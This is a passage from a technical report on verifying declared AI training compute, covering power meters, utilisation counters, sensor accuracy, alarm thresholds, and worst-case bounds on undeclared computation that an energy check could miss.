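The verifier assumes a high utilisation so that an operator who runs its chips more efficiently than expected can't use the surplus for undeclared work. If the verifier assumes 50% for the H100 in the example, which really ran at 40%, the halved report accounts for 9.6 of the 24 active hours, but even the accurate report accounts for only 19.2. An honest operator would have to explain almost five hours of apparently missing work. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best utilisation achievable in practice and giving operators technical help to reach it. They note that real utilisation ranges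 from below 1% to about 90%.

The second method estimates the operations from the power draw:

C = ∫ P(t) × η(t) dt

Here P(t) is the measured power at time t and η(t) is the number of operations the chip performs per joule. This is the energy check from the earlier sections with a trusted meter. η causes the same difficulties as energy per operation did, and it also varies with temperature and wear. The estimate includes operations that the chips repeated to save memory, so the verifier has to limit how many of these an operator may claim. Forbidding them would make training considerably less efficient.

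The third method compares the pattern a chip shows with the signature expected of its declared workload, such as the way power draw rises and falls. An hour counts as explained if the two match. Baker and colleagues worry that an operator might be able to compress a workload into fewer chip-hours while keeping its signature. The declared work would then appear to fill the whole period, leaving the saved chip-hours free for other work. They don't know whether this is possible and recommend testing it. The attacks on the H200 don't settle the question because they involved disguising one type of work as another, not fitting declared work into less time.

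Baker and colleagues conclude that even the best off-chip methods would be imprecise and best suited to situations where a small fraction of undeclared computing doesn't matter much. They expect this to be the case in the early years of an agreement, because developers will need less and less compute over time to reach a given level of capability.

### Installing the meters

Off-chip meters are attractive mainly because they can be added to existing machines, whereas new chips would take years. Cankaya wants a system that takes weeks or months to deploy and costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%.

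Measuring each chip separately would be a large project. Baker and colleagues cite an industry estimate that NVIDIA shipped 1.5 to 2 million H100 chips alone in 2024. The H200 in the current-probe experiment was a plug-in card with its own power cable, so a clamp was easy to attach. Many AI servers instead mount the chips directly on a board, and measuring each one separately might require redesigning the server to put a sensor between every chip and its power supply.

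Metering a whole server is much simpler, since ordinary electricity meters could go on the equipment that distributes power to each server. But the reading includes processors, fans and network hardware, and the verifier has to subtract their share. In Rahman and Tajdari's test, the rest of a desktop computer drew from 68 W to 230 W depending on what its main processor was doing. That range of about 160 W is more than half of the 250 W gap that appears when a report omits half of one chip's work.

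In a server with eight chips each using 500 W for work, the same swing would be 4% of the power used for work, and a report that halved the work of all eight would leave a gap of 2,000 W. A meter on the whole server could therefore still expose large omissions, but an omission of half the work on one chip would be hard to detect because it is only about 6% of the power used for work. A real server also contains more supporting equipment than a desktop, and nobody appears to have measured how much that equipment's share of the power varies in an AI cluster.

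Meters for a whole building would need even larger corrections, mostly for cooling, and would miss any electricity that arrives by another route. Baker and colleagues suggest inspecting for hidden cables and unmetered generators, and comparing the power readings with the heat the building gives off.

All of these meters need guarding, since an operator with access to the building could move a clamp or open a case. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that their probe would need physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring. Cankaya considers physical security a precondition for the whole scheme, with constant monitoring of the people who enter, the devices they handle and the cables to the verifier's equipment. He lists how to install the taps securely and how to power them as open questions.

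The operator has reason to distrust the meters too, because a hostile verifier could build one that spies on the operator's models or sabotages its chips. Baker and colleagues propose simple, open designs that both sides have inspected, and the operator would take apart a random sample of the meters. Inspectors could read the logs on site under supervision, as nuclear inspectors do.

A mismatch would not prove cheating, because a sensor might have failed or a clerk might have left a server off the list. Cankaya warns that an agreement could collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a violation, and that operators could pass off real violations as faults if it treated none as violations. He suggests that the parties agree on a series of steps for investigating a discrepancy, and test the system beforehand to learn its typical false alarms.

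Domestic regulators may be able to avoid some of this when a developer rents its chips, because the data-centre owner's electricity meters could serve as the off-chip meter. Those meters would have to measure each customer's servers separately. If the developer owns the building or is backed by a state, the verifier has to install its own meters.

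## How closely honest readings agree

A verifier with trustworthy readings still has to decide how far a report can differ from them before it counts as false. If honest reports differ from the readings by up to 10%, the verifier can't accuse an operator over a 5% gap. This spread limits every kind of check, including one that uses an off-chip meter. Engineers have measured parts of it, mostly to save money or electricity rather than to catch cheating.

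### Estimating utilisation from two counters

The most direct evidence comes from Pedersen and colleagues, the NVIDIA engineers who wanted an efficiency figure for every job on the company's chips. Training software can report utilisation, but only about 20% of the jobs in one internal review did so. They therefore estimated it from the busy share of the matrix units, a, and the clock speed, f:

U = a × f / f_max

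U is the share of its peak speed the chip achieved, and f_max is the matrix units' maximum clock speed. The formula does not include the number format, but a verifier still needs it to convert U into a number of operations.

The study examined five reasons why the estimate could be wrong.

| Source of error | Effect on the estimate | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros that software adds to fill out matrices | Too high | 2–5% on average for matrices at least 4,096 wide, over 50% for some below 512 |
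| Reading the clock only every 30 seconds | Random | ±0.22 percentage points over 50 minutes |
| Using the wrong maximum clock (1,980 MHz instead of 1,830 MHz on an H100) | Too low | 8% |
| Work outside the matrix units | Too low | About 0.2% of a transformer layer's operations |
| Number format | Speed gain over TF32 slightly too high | 4% at 16 bits, 7% at 8 bits, 11% at 4 bits |

The engineers then ran 500 matrix multiplications of random sizes for each of seven combinations of chip and number format, on the H100 and the newer Blackwell-generation GB200. With 16-bit numbers on an H100, the average error was 1.9 percentage points, and correcting for the added zeros reduced it to 0.06. After this correction, at least 95% of the tests in every combination were within two points. The correction hardly helped on the GB200, where the estimates stayed about one point too low, probably because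 of how the profiler sampled the counters.

Making the correction requires profiling the program itself, which a verifier may not be able to do. But the chips do perform operations on the added zeros, so a report of everything they executed should include those operations. The correction matters only if the operator calculated its total from the model's design.

On a chip running at 25% of its peak, an error of two percentage points amounts to 8% of the operations.

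### Agreement on real training jobs

Pedersen and colleagues also compared the counters with the training software's figures for 608 jobs, which ran on between 8 and 5,888 H100s over two weeks in 2025. Average utilisation was 25.1% according to the software and 25.0% according to the counters. For individual jobs, however, the two figures differed by 6.2 percentage points on average, about a quarter of average utilisation.

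The correlation was 0.53, where 1 would mean all the jobs lay on a straight line. It rose to 0.78, the figure in the study's summary, when the researchers left out 82 jobs whose software had miscounted the operations.

| Chips per job | Jobs | Utilisation reported by software | Average gap, in points | Gap as a share of the reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 48 | 23.8% | 12.2 | 51% |
| 64 | 52 | 23.6% | 2.2 | 9% |
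| 288 | 65 | 40.1% | 18.0 | 45% |
| 512 | 144 | 23.9% | 3.6 | 15% |
| 1,024 | 49 | 35.0% | 4.1 | 12% |
| 2,944 | 33 | 24.0% | 2.6 | 11% |
| 5,888 | 9 | 13.6% | 1.5 | 11% |

Large jobs, which matter most for compute thresholds, agreed better than most small ones, but an 11% gap could still hide a 10% omission. The gap also hardly varied among the largest jobs. At 2,944 chips, it was 2.6 points with a spread of 0.3. This suggests the gap came from something the jobs shared, such as the model or the software's formula. A verifier could measure such a gap and allow for it, but averaging over more chips wouldn't remove it.

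Averaging removes random noise. During a month of training on 6,144 GB200 chips, the correlation between the software and counter figures was 0.72 from moment to moment, but 0.98 across the run's 174 jobs after the researchers averaged them within each job. The higher correlation doesn't show that the totals are right, because it would be just as high if the software had omitted a fifth of the operations in every job. The average difference between the software and counter figures, which was less than one point, is more informative.

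### Misreports that the counters exposed

One job on 288 chips seemed to be among the most efficient in the fleet, with a reported utilisation of 54.27%, but the counters measured 25.58%. The job trained a mixture-of-experts model that compresses its data from 2,048 numbers per token to 512 before sending it to the sub-networks. The software had counted operations as if the data kept its full size, which made the total about three times too high. With the right formula, the software's figure fell to 18.45%.

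This is the closest published example of cross-checking a compute report and finding it wrong, but the mistake was honest, it overstated the computing, and nobody had tampered with the counters. Even the corrected figure was 28% below the counters' figure. Repeated calculations, added zeros or another mistake in the formula could explain that gap, but to a verifier it would look as large as one caused by a serious omission.

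The team also found an honest under-report. On a job training an image and video model on 256 GB200s, the software reported 26% and the counters 34%. The software had ignored the forward pass that the chips repeated to save memory. This repeat adds a fourth unit of work to the usual three, so the software missed about a quarter of the total. Including it raised the software's figure to 33%.

Since the European guidelines let providers leave out this repeated work, a report that follows them could be a quarter below the counters.

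Reported figures can agree closely with the counters when the formula is right. After NVIDIA fixed a different miscount in its software, the reported figures for runs of a similar model on 1,536 chips were 17.8–18.0%, against 18.5–18.7% from the counters, a relative gap of 3–4%.

Honest counter readings can also appear to contradict each other. Wassermann and colleagues found that the share of processing blocks in use on an H100 sometimes exceeded the share of time the chip was working at all. The first is a share of clock cycles and the second a share of time. An idle chip slows its clock, so idle periods contribute few cycles. A verifier who compared the raw readings would have accused honest operators. In tests against NVIDIA's detailed profiler, two of the cycle-based readings were off by 28 and 9 percentage points on average. Correcting for clock speed reduced the errors to 2.3 and 0.95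 points.

### How accurate the power sensors are

NVIDIA used to state that its chips' power readings were accurate to within 5 watts. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested more than 70 GPUs and checked those in their own lab against an external meter. They found the error was proportional to the power and usually within 5%, which is up to 35 W on an H100 drawing 700 W. NVIDIA's documentation now suggests 5% too, according to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026).

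The sensor measures the voltage across a small resistor whose true resistance varies slightly from card to card, so each card reads consistently high or low. When Yang and colleagues plotted the readings from one RTX 3090 against the external meter, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line, but the line had the wrong slope.

The sensor also misses most of a program's running time on the A100 and H100, because each instantaneous reading is an average over 25 milliseconds and a new one appears only every 100 milliseconds. In tests, energy figures based on uncorrected readings from a single run were wrong by 39% on average. Repeating the program and spacing out the repetitions reduced the error to about 5%, roughly the cards' own calibration error. Over weeks of training, the errors from these gaps should mostly average out, but the calibration error would remain.

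Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, compared readings from an H100 server with those of a calibrated laboratory meter. NVML readings correlated with the meter at 0.98–0.99. Readings from NVIDIA's command-line tool correlated at 0.99 over complete training runs but only 0.64 over single passes through the training data, because the tool often returned too few samples in a single pass.

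The internal sensors missed 783 W of the server's power when it was idle and 941 W in a stress test, after subtracting the readings for the processors, memory and GPUs from the total. This 158 W difference matters for a meter on the whole server because it is about 8% of the power of four chips drawing 500 W each.

Agreement between two readings of the same sensor is weak evidence that the sensor is accurate. *MelT* (2026), a paper on audio-processing software, found that the energy total from NVIDIA boards matched an estimate from sampled power to within 1%. The paper treats this as an independent check, but both figures come from the same board and probably from the same resistor, so they would share its error.

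### Predicting power from operations

Energy wouldn't be exactly proportional to operations even if power sensors were perfect. In *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, Enskat and Wiesner (2026) measured both in almost 3,000 training runs on six GPU models. For each GPU model, they fitted a straight line to predict power from utilisation. The average error ranged from 3.5% to 13.7% across the models.

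Fitting a separate line for each number format and batch size (the number of examples the chip processes at once) cut the error to around 1%, close to the difference between repeated runs of the same program. A verifier who knows these two settings could accept a much narrower range of readings as honest. The result also helps explain why the V100 estimator, which uses one formula for every workload, was typically 13–15% off. *Wattchmen* (2026) models energy use in more detail but still reports average errors of up to 15%.

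The 1% figure is optimistic, because Enskat and Wiesner tested the lines on the same runs they used to fit them. They also tested one chip at a time and took power readings from the built-in sensors. Small errors in power also become larger errors in estimated operations. On the A100, one percentage point of utilisation added about 4.5 W, so at 28% utilisation a 5 W error changes the estimate by roughly 4%.

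The relation between utilisation and power did not hold when memory limited the chip. Increasing the batch size from 1 to 128 examples raised the A100's utilisation about 70-fold, from 0.4% to 28% of its peak, but raised its power draw by less than two thirds, from 189 W to 307 W.

### Differences between chips of the same model

Chips of the same model rarely perform identically. In *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022) ran the same matrix multiplication on most of the GPUs in five American research clusters. Excluding outliers, running times within a cluster varied by 7–9%. Running times for training an image-recognition model varied by 22%. Some V100s drew about 250 W while others drew close to the 300 W limit.

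*PRISM* (Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) measured how much chip performance varies in Meta's data centres. Across more than 20,000 chips from four NVIDIA models, the time for the same matrix multiplication varied by 1.6–14% between chips. On a single chip, it varied by 1–6.5% over 1,000 repetitions. The average clock speeds of 286,212 H100s, all at 100% utilisation, ranged from about 945 to 1,980 MHz.

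Differences in clock speed between chips hardly affect the ratio of operations to active cycles, because a slower chip completes fewer cycles as well as fewer operations. They do affect energy per operation and operations per chip-hour. On A100s, Golden and colleagues observed a 500 MHz spread in clock speed that corresponded to a 140 W difference in power.

Much of the variation between chips is stable. Sinha and colleagues got consistent results on different days and at different times. *GEM* (2026), which covered Amazon's Trainium, AMD's MI300X and NVIDIA's L40, found that the fastest and slowest chips stayed the same when the batch size changed. The verifier could therefore make a trusted recording for each chip. Comparing later reports with that recording would also cancel out the chip's sensor error, which would appear in both. For a large cluster, this would take thousands of supervised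 recordings, and a new one whenever the operator replaced a chip.

### What newer chips change

Most of this evidence is about older hardware. NVIDIA launched the V100 in 2017, and the newest chips in the broad survey of power sensors were the H100 and the GH200, which combines a GPU and a central processor in one package. On the GH200, Yang and colleagues found that the "instant" power reading included the central processor's power, and that the sensor measured the GPU for only 20 of every 100 milliseconds.

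The newer B200 and B300 can draw 1,000 W and 1,100 W, so a 5% error at full power would be at least 50 W. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026), a benchmark of both, relied on the built-in sensor of one chip in each group of eight and assumed that the other seven drew similar power. In a July 2026 talk, *Tooling More Tools*, Huo described the power reporting of the RTX 5090, a consumer card of the same generation, as not particularly well studied and listed accuracy tests as future work. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of the sensors in Blackwell data-centre chips, so the 5% figure is only a reasonable guess for them.

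AMD's chips raise a similar problem. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) notes that AMD doesn't document the period over which the MI250X averages its power readings.

### Setting an alarm threshold

Suppose the verifier divides the reported number of operations by the number that the other readings imply. An honest report should give a ratio of about 1, with some scatter. For illustration, assume the scatter is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5%, so that about two thirds of honest ratios fall between 0.95 and 1.05.

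The verifier raises an alarm when the result falls below a threshold. To limit false alarms to 0.1% of honest results, the threshold must be 3.09 standard deviations below 1, or about 0.85. A report that omits 10% of the operations gives a result of about 0.9, so it causes an alarm only when random error lowers the result below 0.85, which happens about 14% of the time. Allowing false alarms on 5% of honest results would raise the detection rate to 64%.

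If the verifier ran this check every day on 10,000 chips, an honest operator would cause ten false alarms a day on average, or 3,650 a year. The chance of a day without any alarm would be about 1 in 22,000.

A single alarm is therefore very weak evidence of a false report, but the number of alarms across the fleet is informative. If the errors on different chips are independent, an honest fleet would produce 22 or more alarms on only about one day in four years. If the operator omitted 10% of the operations on every chip, there would be around 1,400 alarms a day. So a test that misses most false reports on individual chips can still detect a false report for the whole fleet very reliably.

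Because differences between chips persist, many of the ten daily false alarms would probably come from the same few chips. The verifier could inspect those chips and update their normal ratios.

### Random errors and shared errors

Averaging the results is even more sensitive than counting alarms, as long as the errors differ from chip to chip. A wrong clock speed in the verifier's formula, for example, would push every chip's result in the same direction. If s_shared is the standard deviation of the error that all chips have in common, s_chip is that of the independent error on each chip, and n is the number of chips, the error of the average is

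s = √(s_shared² + s_chip² / n)

Adding chips shrinks only the second term. The table shows the effect for 10,000 chips, with an independent error of 5% per chip and a 0.1% chance of a false alarm.

| Shared error | Average shortfall that causes an alarm | Chance of detecting a 10% omission | Smallest omission detected 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15% | Almost 100% | 0.24% |
| 1% | 3.1% | Almost 100% | 4.7% |
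| 2% | 6.2% | 97% | 9.5% |
| 3% | 9.3% | 60% | 14% |
| 5% | 15.5% | 14% | 24% |

With a shared error of 5%, checking 10,000 chips is no better than checking one. Repeating the test doesn't help either. The shared error is the same every day, so an honest operator who fails because of it will keep failing.

The available studies suggest how large the errors in honest readings are likely to be. Using the wrong maximum clock speed for an H100 would cause a shared error of 8%, although the verifier could easily correct it. The unexplained one-percentage-point error on the GB200 would be about 2% of the operations at 55% utilisation. The consistent 11% gap on the largest NVIDIA jobs shows that the software's formula can cause a larger error than the counters do.

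Power sensors are more promising because their calibration errors may largely cancel out across a fleet. Yang and colleagues found no clear pattern in these errors by model or manufacturer, though they caution that cancellation isn't guaranteed. For example, the resistors in a batch from one supplier could all be slightly off in the same direction. Nobody seems to have measured the average sensor error of a large fleet.

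A verifier could estimate the average error in the fleet's power readings by attaching accurate external meters to a random sample of chips. If calibration errors had a standard deviation of 2.5%, a sample of 100 chips would give that average with a standard error of about 0.25%. This would take far less work than metering every chip permanently, and it would remove most of the shared error in the power readings. It wouldn't correct a wrong assumption about energy per operation, which on an A100 varies twofold for 16-bit arithmetic alone.

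### Combining several tests

The verifier may also run several checks on each chip, comparing the reported operations with cycles, memory bytes, link bytes and energy. Suppose a 10% omission moves each of the four results two standard deviations below normal. The verifier could raise an alarm if any check fails, but each check would then need a stricter threshold to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 0.1%. Together, the four checks would detect the omission about 25% of the time.

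Adding up the evidence works better. Let z_i be the number of standard deviations by which check i is low, k the number of checks, and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two checks. The combined score is

Z = Σz_i / √(k + k(k − 1)ρ)

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and four checks that are each two standard deviations low give a combined score of 4. With the threshold at 3.09, the combined test detects the omission 82% of the time, compared with 14% for one check alone. If ρ is 0.5, the combined score is 2.5 and the detection rate drops to 29%.

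Before combining the checks, the verifier has to measure how strongly their errors correlate on honest chips, especially for pairs such as NVIDIA's energy total and its sampled power.

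## How much undeclared computing an energy check leaves room for

An operator who wants to hide work can exploit more than measurement error, because it chooses the programs, number formats and data, and each of these changes how much energy an operation uses. The scatter of honest readings therefore understates how much undeclared work could escape an energy check. Kimpson and colleagues studied how many undeclared operations an NVIDIA A100 could execute without using more energy than an honest run might. Their study is the most direct published measurement of a ratio check's strength, though it covers only the ratio of energy to operations.

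### What the calculation assumes

The verifier has a meter that the operator can't alter. Its readings differ from the true power only by random noise, which the calculation ignores because it averages out over a long period.

The second assumption is that the declared work ran. A power meter can't confirm this, so the verifier needs another method, such as re-running samples of the work or checking a cryptographic proof. If part of the declared work never ran, the energy allowed for it could have powered undeclared work, and the calculation would underestimate how much undeclared work was possible.

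The verifier knows nothing else for certain. The operator decides how much energy each operation uses, how much power the chip draws while idle, and how much of the chip's time goes to declared and undeclared work.

The calculation counts the operations that the hardware executes, which can be far more than the model needs. In *TokenJoule*, Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that an A100 serving a language model to a few users at a time executed up to 64 times as many matrix operations as necessary, because it padded small matrices with zeros. A verifier who calculated the expected energy from the model's design alone would get a very different answer from one who counted the operations the chip executed.

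Kimpson and colleagues express undeclared work as a share of the chip's capacity, which is the number of operations it could execute in the period at its peak speed for the declared number format. An A100 peaks at 312 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, so its capacity for one day is about 2.7 × 10^19 FLOP.

### The energy limit and the time limit

Let C_dec be the number of declared operations and C_und the number of undeclared ones, with r_dec and r_und as their average energies per operation. With E₀ as the overhead energy, the chip uses

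E = r_dec × C_dec + r_und × C_und + E₀

The verifier knows only E and C_dec. As before, the report passes if

E ≤ r_max × C_dec + E₀,max

Substituting the first equation into the second gives a limit on the undeclared operations:

C_und ≤ [(r_max − r_dec) × C_dec + (E₀,max − E₀)] / r_und

The verifier can't measure r_dec, E₀ or r_und separately, so it has to assume the values that leave the most room. In each case this is the lowest value the chip can reach. Dividing by the chip's capacity, and writing U for the share of the capacity that the declared work takes up, gives

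energy limit = U × (r_max − r_min) / r_und + ΔP₀ / (r_und × H)

Here r_min is the lowest energy per declared operation, ΔP₀ is the difference between the highest and lowest overhead power, and H is the peak speed. The first term grows with declared work because the verifier is uncertain about the energy of each declared operation. The second term does not depend on how much work the operator declares.

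Undeclared work also takes time. The declared work occupies at least a share U of the period, even at peak speed, so at most 1 − U is left:

time limit = (1 − U) × g

The factor g is the chip's peak speed in the undeclared work's number format divided by its peak speed in the declared work's format. An A100 handles 8-bit integers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so g is 2 if the declared work uses 16 bits and the undeclared work uses 8. Because g can be greater than 1, the result can be more than one full capacity.

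Undeclared work has to fit under both limits, so the smaller one is the bound. As U rises, the energy limit rises and the time limit falls, so the bound is highest where they meet. With s for (r_max − r_min) / r_und and b for ΔP₀ / (r_und × H), that happens at

U = (g − b) / (s + g)

and the bound there is

g × (s + b) / (s + g)

### What changes the energy of an operation

Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy of one matrix multiplication on an A100 in 60 variations, covering every combination of five number formats, two memory layouts and six kinds of data. To find the effect of one factor, they held the other two fixed and divided the highest energy by the lowest, then took the median of these ratios.

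| Factor | Highest energy ÷ lowest | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 13.5 | Measured |
| Values of the data | 1.88 | Measured |
| Where the data sits in memory | 1.04 | Measured |
| Supply voltage | About 1.5 | Assumed |

The three measured factors multiply to 26.5. The actual spread was 24.8-fold, from 0.786 pJ per operation for 8-bit integers to 19.5 pJ for 32-bit numbers, so treating the factors as independent is accurate to about 7%.

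The number format matters most, partly because it determines which circuits do the arithmetic. An A100 does ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on its general arithmetic units, not its matrix units. Karfakis and colleagues list 12.97 pJ for a 16-bit operation on the general units and 0.70 pJ for one on the matrix units, so much of the 13.5-fold range probably comes from the choice of circuit. A verifier who can confirm the format of the declared work can remove this source of variation from the estimate of that work's energy.

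Data values affect energy use because a circuit uses energy when its bits change. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) changed only the numbers in a 64-bit matrix multiplication on an A100 and saw power vary by up to 67%. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the version that drew more power was also about 4% slower, so it used about 1.74 times as much energy per operation. That paper also cites later tests in which power changed by nearly 40%.

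The factor for memory location is small only because Kimpson and colleagues chose a program that does many operations for each byte fetched, multiplying two 2,048 by 2,048 matrices. Karfakis and colleagues put the energy needed to move a byte to or from an A100's main memory at about 105 pJ. That adds 0.05 pJ to each operation for the ideal version of attention described earlier, which does 2,048 FLOP per byte. The standard version does 62 FLOP per byte, so it adds 1.7 pJ, more than twice the energy of the arithmetic.

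Kimpson and colleagues couldn't measure the effect of voltage because the computing centre didn't let users set the clock speed, which stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 MHz. They assumed that the voltage varies by about 10% either way. Squaring the ratio of the highest voltage to the lowest gives an energy range of (1.1 / 0.9)², or a factor of about 1.5.

Two other studies suggest that this assumption is reasonable for an A100, and perhaps a little low. Braga, Kemme and colleagues (2026), in *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning*, trained Llama 3 8B on the same type of chip. Training at 1,170 MHz used 22% less energy and took 18% longer than at the maximum of 1,410 MHz. If overhead made up a fifth of the energy at full speed, the energy per operation above overhead would have been about 1.47 times as high at full speed as at 1,170 MHz. *Going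 green* (2022) reports software settings that made matrix multiplication on an A100 50.9% more energy-efficient at a 27.5% lower speed. That figure includes overhead, so the effect on the operations alone was probably larger.

### From the measurements to 1.16

The bound also depends on the range of overhead power and the least energy an undeclared operation could use. Kimpson and colleagues measured an idle A100 in five states, from a cold chip with no program loaded to one that had just finished heavy work. Its power ranged from 62.9 to 96.2 W. Allowing for a 5% meter error in each direction widened the range to 59.8 to 101.0 W, a span of 41.2 W.

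To estimate the energy undeclared work uses, the researchers ran a fixed amount of declared work in each ten-second period, added different amounts of extra work, and measured how much the energy rose. Each extra operation added 0.53 pJ with 8-bit integers and 0.77 pJ with 16-bit numbers. Dividing total energy by total operations would have given values 0.26–0.39 pJ higher, because it includes power the chip draws anyway. They used slightly lower values, 0.51 and 0.76 pJ, in the bound on undeclared work to allow for error in the estimates.

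| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Energy per declared 16-bit operation (r_min to r_max) | 1.10–2.19 pJ |
| Lowest energy per undeclared 8-bit operation (r_und) | 0.51 pJ |
| Range of overhead power (ΔP₀) | 41.2 W |
| Peak speed at 16 bits (H) | 312 TFLOP/s |
| Speed of 8-bit work relative to 16-bit work (g) | 2 |

The narrow range for declared operations assumes that the verifier has confirmed the 16-bit format. The calculation is then

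s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 2.14

b = 41.2 / (0.51 × 312) ≈ 0.26

U = (2 − 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) ≈ 0.42

bound = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16

In the worst case, a chip that declared 42% of its capacity could have executed another 116% of capacity without failing the check. The undeclared work would be 2.8 times the declared work, so the report would cover about 27% of the total.

The same formulas give the bound at other levels of declared utilisation.

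| Declared share of capacity | Energy limit | Time limit | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 1.80 | 0.47 |
| 25% | 0.79 | 1.50 | 0.79 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 2.39 | 0 | 0 |

A chip whose declared work fills its capacity can't do any undeclared work, but real clusters rarely run close to capacity. The average job in the NVIDIA comparison of software and counter figures ran at about 25% of peak speed. At that level, the energy check leaves room for undeclared work equal to 3.2 times the declared work.

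The bound depends on which operations count. It falls to 0.66 if the undeclared work also has to run at 16 bits. California's threshold includes integer operations, so the higher figure applies there. The EU's threshold counts only floating-point operations, so 0.66 is the better guide for an A100.

The time limit uses NVIDIA's published peak speeds, which real programs don't reach. When Kimpson and colleagues instead used the speeds their own programs achieved, the figure fell from 1.16 to 0.91.

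### A demonstrated gap of 0.41

The bound of 1.16 assumes the lowest energy per declared operation, the lowest overhead and the lowest energy per undeclared operation all at once, which may be impossible in a real run. Kimpson and colleagues therefore tested how much undeclared work a chip could do without failing the check.

The researchers compared pairs of ten-second runs on a second A100. Both runs in a pair performed the same declared operations, but one also did undeclared work. The researchers adjusted this dishonest run until it used about as much energy as the honest one. It passed the check if its energy was no more than three standard deviations above the average for repeated honest runs.

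| Declared share of capacity | Undeclared work that passed | Theoretical bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| 15% | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| 21.6% | 0.41 | 0.72 |

In all three cases, the undeclared work was about 1.9 times the declared work, so about two thirds of the operations would have been missing from the report. In the last case, the highest reading among the runs with undeclared work was below the alarm threshold by only 0.86% of the honest average.

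The largest possible gap for this check is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16 of a chip's capacity. The lower figure comes from a real chip, and the upper one is the most that the measured ranges could allow. The undeclared work in the demonstration consisted of artificial matrix multiplications, so the demonstration doesn't prove that an operator could train a useful model within the same gap.

The demonstration stopped at 0.41 partly because the programs that Kimpson and colleagues used were too slow to finish both declared and undeclared work within ten seconds when the declared share was above about 24%. At 24% the theoretical bound is 0.77, but a faster program might fit in more work, so they don't offer that as a general limit. The result still suggests that a verifier who knows how long the declared work takes could set a tighter limit on undeclared computing than one who knows only its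 energy use.

### What tightens the bound

Kimpson and colleagues then calculated how much the bound falls as the verifier learns more or makes stronger assumptions about the operator. Each row below adds to the information and assumptions in the rows above it. The worst-case figures are theirs, and the last two columns apply the same formulas to a chip with a declared share of 25%.

| What the verifier adds | Worst case | Room at 25% declared | Compared with the declared work |
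|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted meter and confirmed number format | 1.16 | 0.79 | 3.2 times |
| Re-running the declared work, with the clock speed known | 0.34 | 0.28 | 1.1 times |
| Assuming the undeclared work resembles a language model | 0.071 | 0.057 | 23% |
| A narrower range for overhead | 0.059 | 0.045 | 18% |

Re-running the declared work lets the verifier measure its energy per operation on the real data, so the uncertainty shrinks from the range of 1.10–2.19 pJ to the difference between the verifier's chips and the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues assumed a difference of 0.05 pJ, based on three more A100s whose results agreed to within 2–3%, but they had no data for chips of different types. If the difference were 0.2 pJ, as it might be between chips from different makers, the bound would be about 0.54 instead of 0.34. The surveys of large fleets described earlier found wide differences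 in clock speed and power between chips of the same model, so a few A100s from one computing centre may understate the difference.

The fall to 0.071 comes from assuming that the operator's undeclared operations do useful work, not from any new reading. The figure of 0.51 pJ for an undeclared operation came from multiplying zeros, which does nothing useful. To estimate how much energy useful work needs, Kimpson and colleagues took one layer from Pythia-6.9B, a trained language model, converted most of its arithmetic to 8-bit integers, and ran it on real text. It used 2.54 or 3.21 pJ per operation, depending on the setup. At those rates, a given amount of spare energy would cover only about a fifth as many operations as at 0.51 pJ. However, they tested only these two setups and don't claim that all useful work needs at least this much energy.

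A verifier could instead assume only that the undeclared work runs at 16 bits, since developers are unlikely to train a leading model in 8-bit integers. This lowers the re-running figure from 0.34 to 0.23. The assumption is easier to defend than the one about language models, but it leaves about three times as much room for undeclared computing.

The last step cuts the uncertainty in overhead from 41.2 to 31.3 W, because a chip that is working throughout the period can't have the overhead of a cold chip with no program loaded. Overhead still accounts for about 70% of the remaining bound of 0.059. If the verifier could measure overhead directly through a trusted channel, the bound would fall to 0.030.

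These figures are shares of the chip's capacity, so they are larger as shares of the declared work. At 25% utilisation, even the tightest step in the table leaves room for 18% more operations than the operator declared. If the same held across a whole cluster, a developer who declared 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP could have used just over 10^25, the European threshold.

### Why re-running needs the clock speed

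The reduction from 1.16 to 0.34 depends on the verifier knowing the operator's clock speed. When the verifier re-runs the declared work, it measures the energy at its own chip's clock speed and voltage. If the operator's chips ran at a different speed, their energy per operation could have differed by a factor of up to about 1.5 without the verifier knowing. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that the bound would then stay at about 1. With the published inputs, the formula gives a similar result of 0.99 if the energy per declared operation could be anywhere from 1.46 to 2.19 pJ, a 1.5-fold range.

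Knowing the clock speed without re-running the work helps just as little. The range of 1.10–2.19 pJ was measured at an almost constant clock speed, so the figure of 1.16 already excludes the effect of voltage. A verifier who didn't know the clock speed would have to accept an even wider range.

| | Clock speed unknown | Clock speed known |
|---|---|---|
| Declared work not re-run | Above 1.16 | About 1.16 |
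| Declared work re-run | About 1 | 0.34 |

This is the clearest evidence so far for adding a second trusted reading to an energy meter, but that reading has to resolve an uncertainty that the other evidence leaves open. Re-running removes the uncertainty caused by data values, and the clock reading removes the uncertainty caused by voltage. If either uncertainty remains, the bound on undeclared computing stays near a full chip's capacity.

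Kimpson and colleagues see three ways to learn the clock speed. The chip could report it through a channel the operator can't alter, the data centre could fix it by policy, or an antenna near the machine could pick it up from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. They say none of these can be deployed today. Baker and colleagues had also listed magnetic measurements among the readings that might help a verifier work out how many operations a chip performs per joule.

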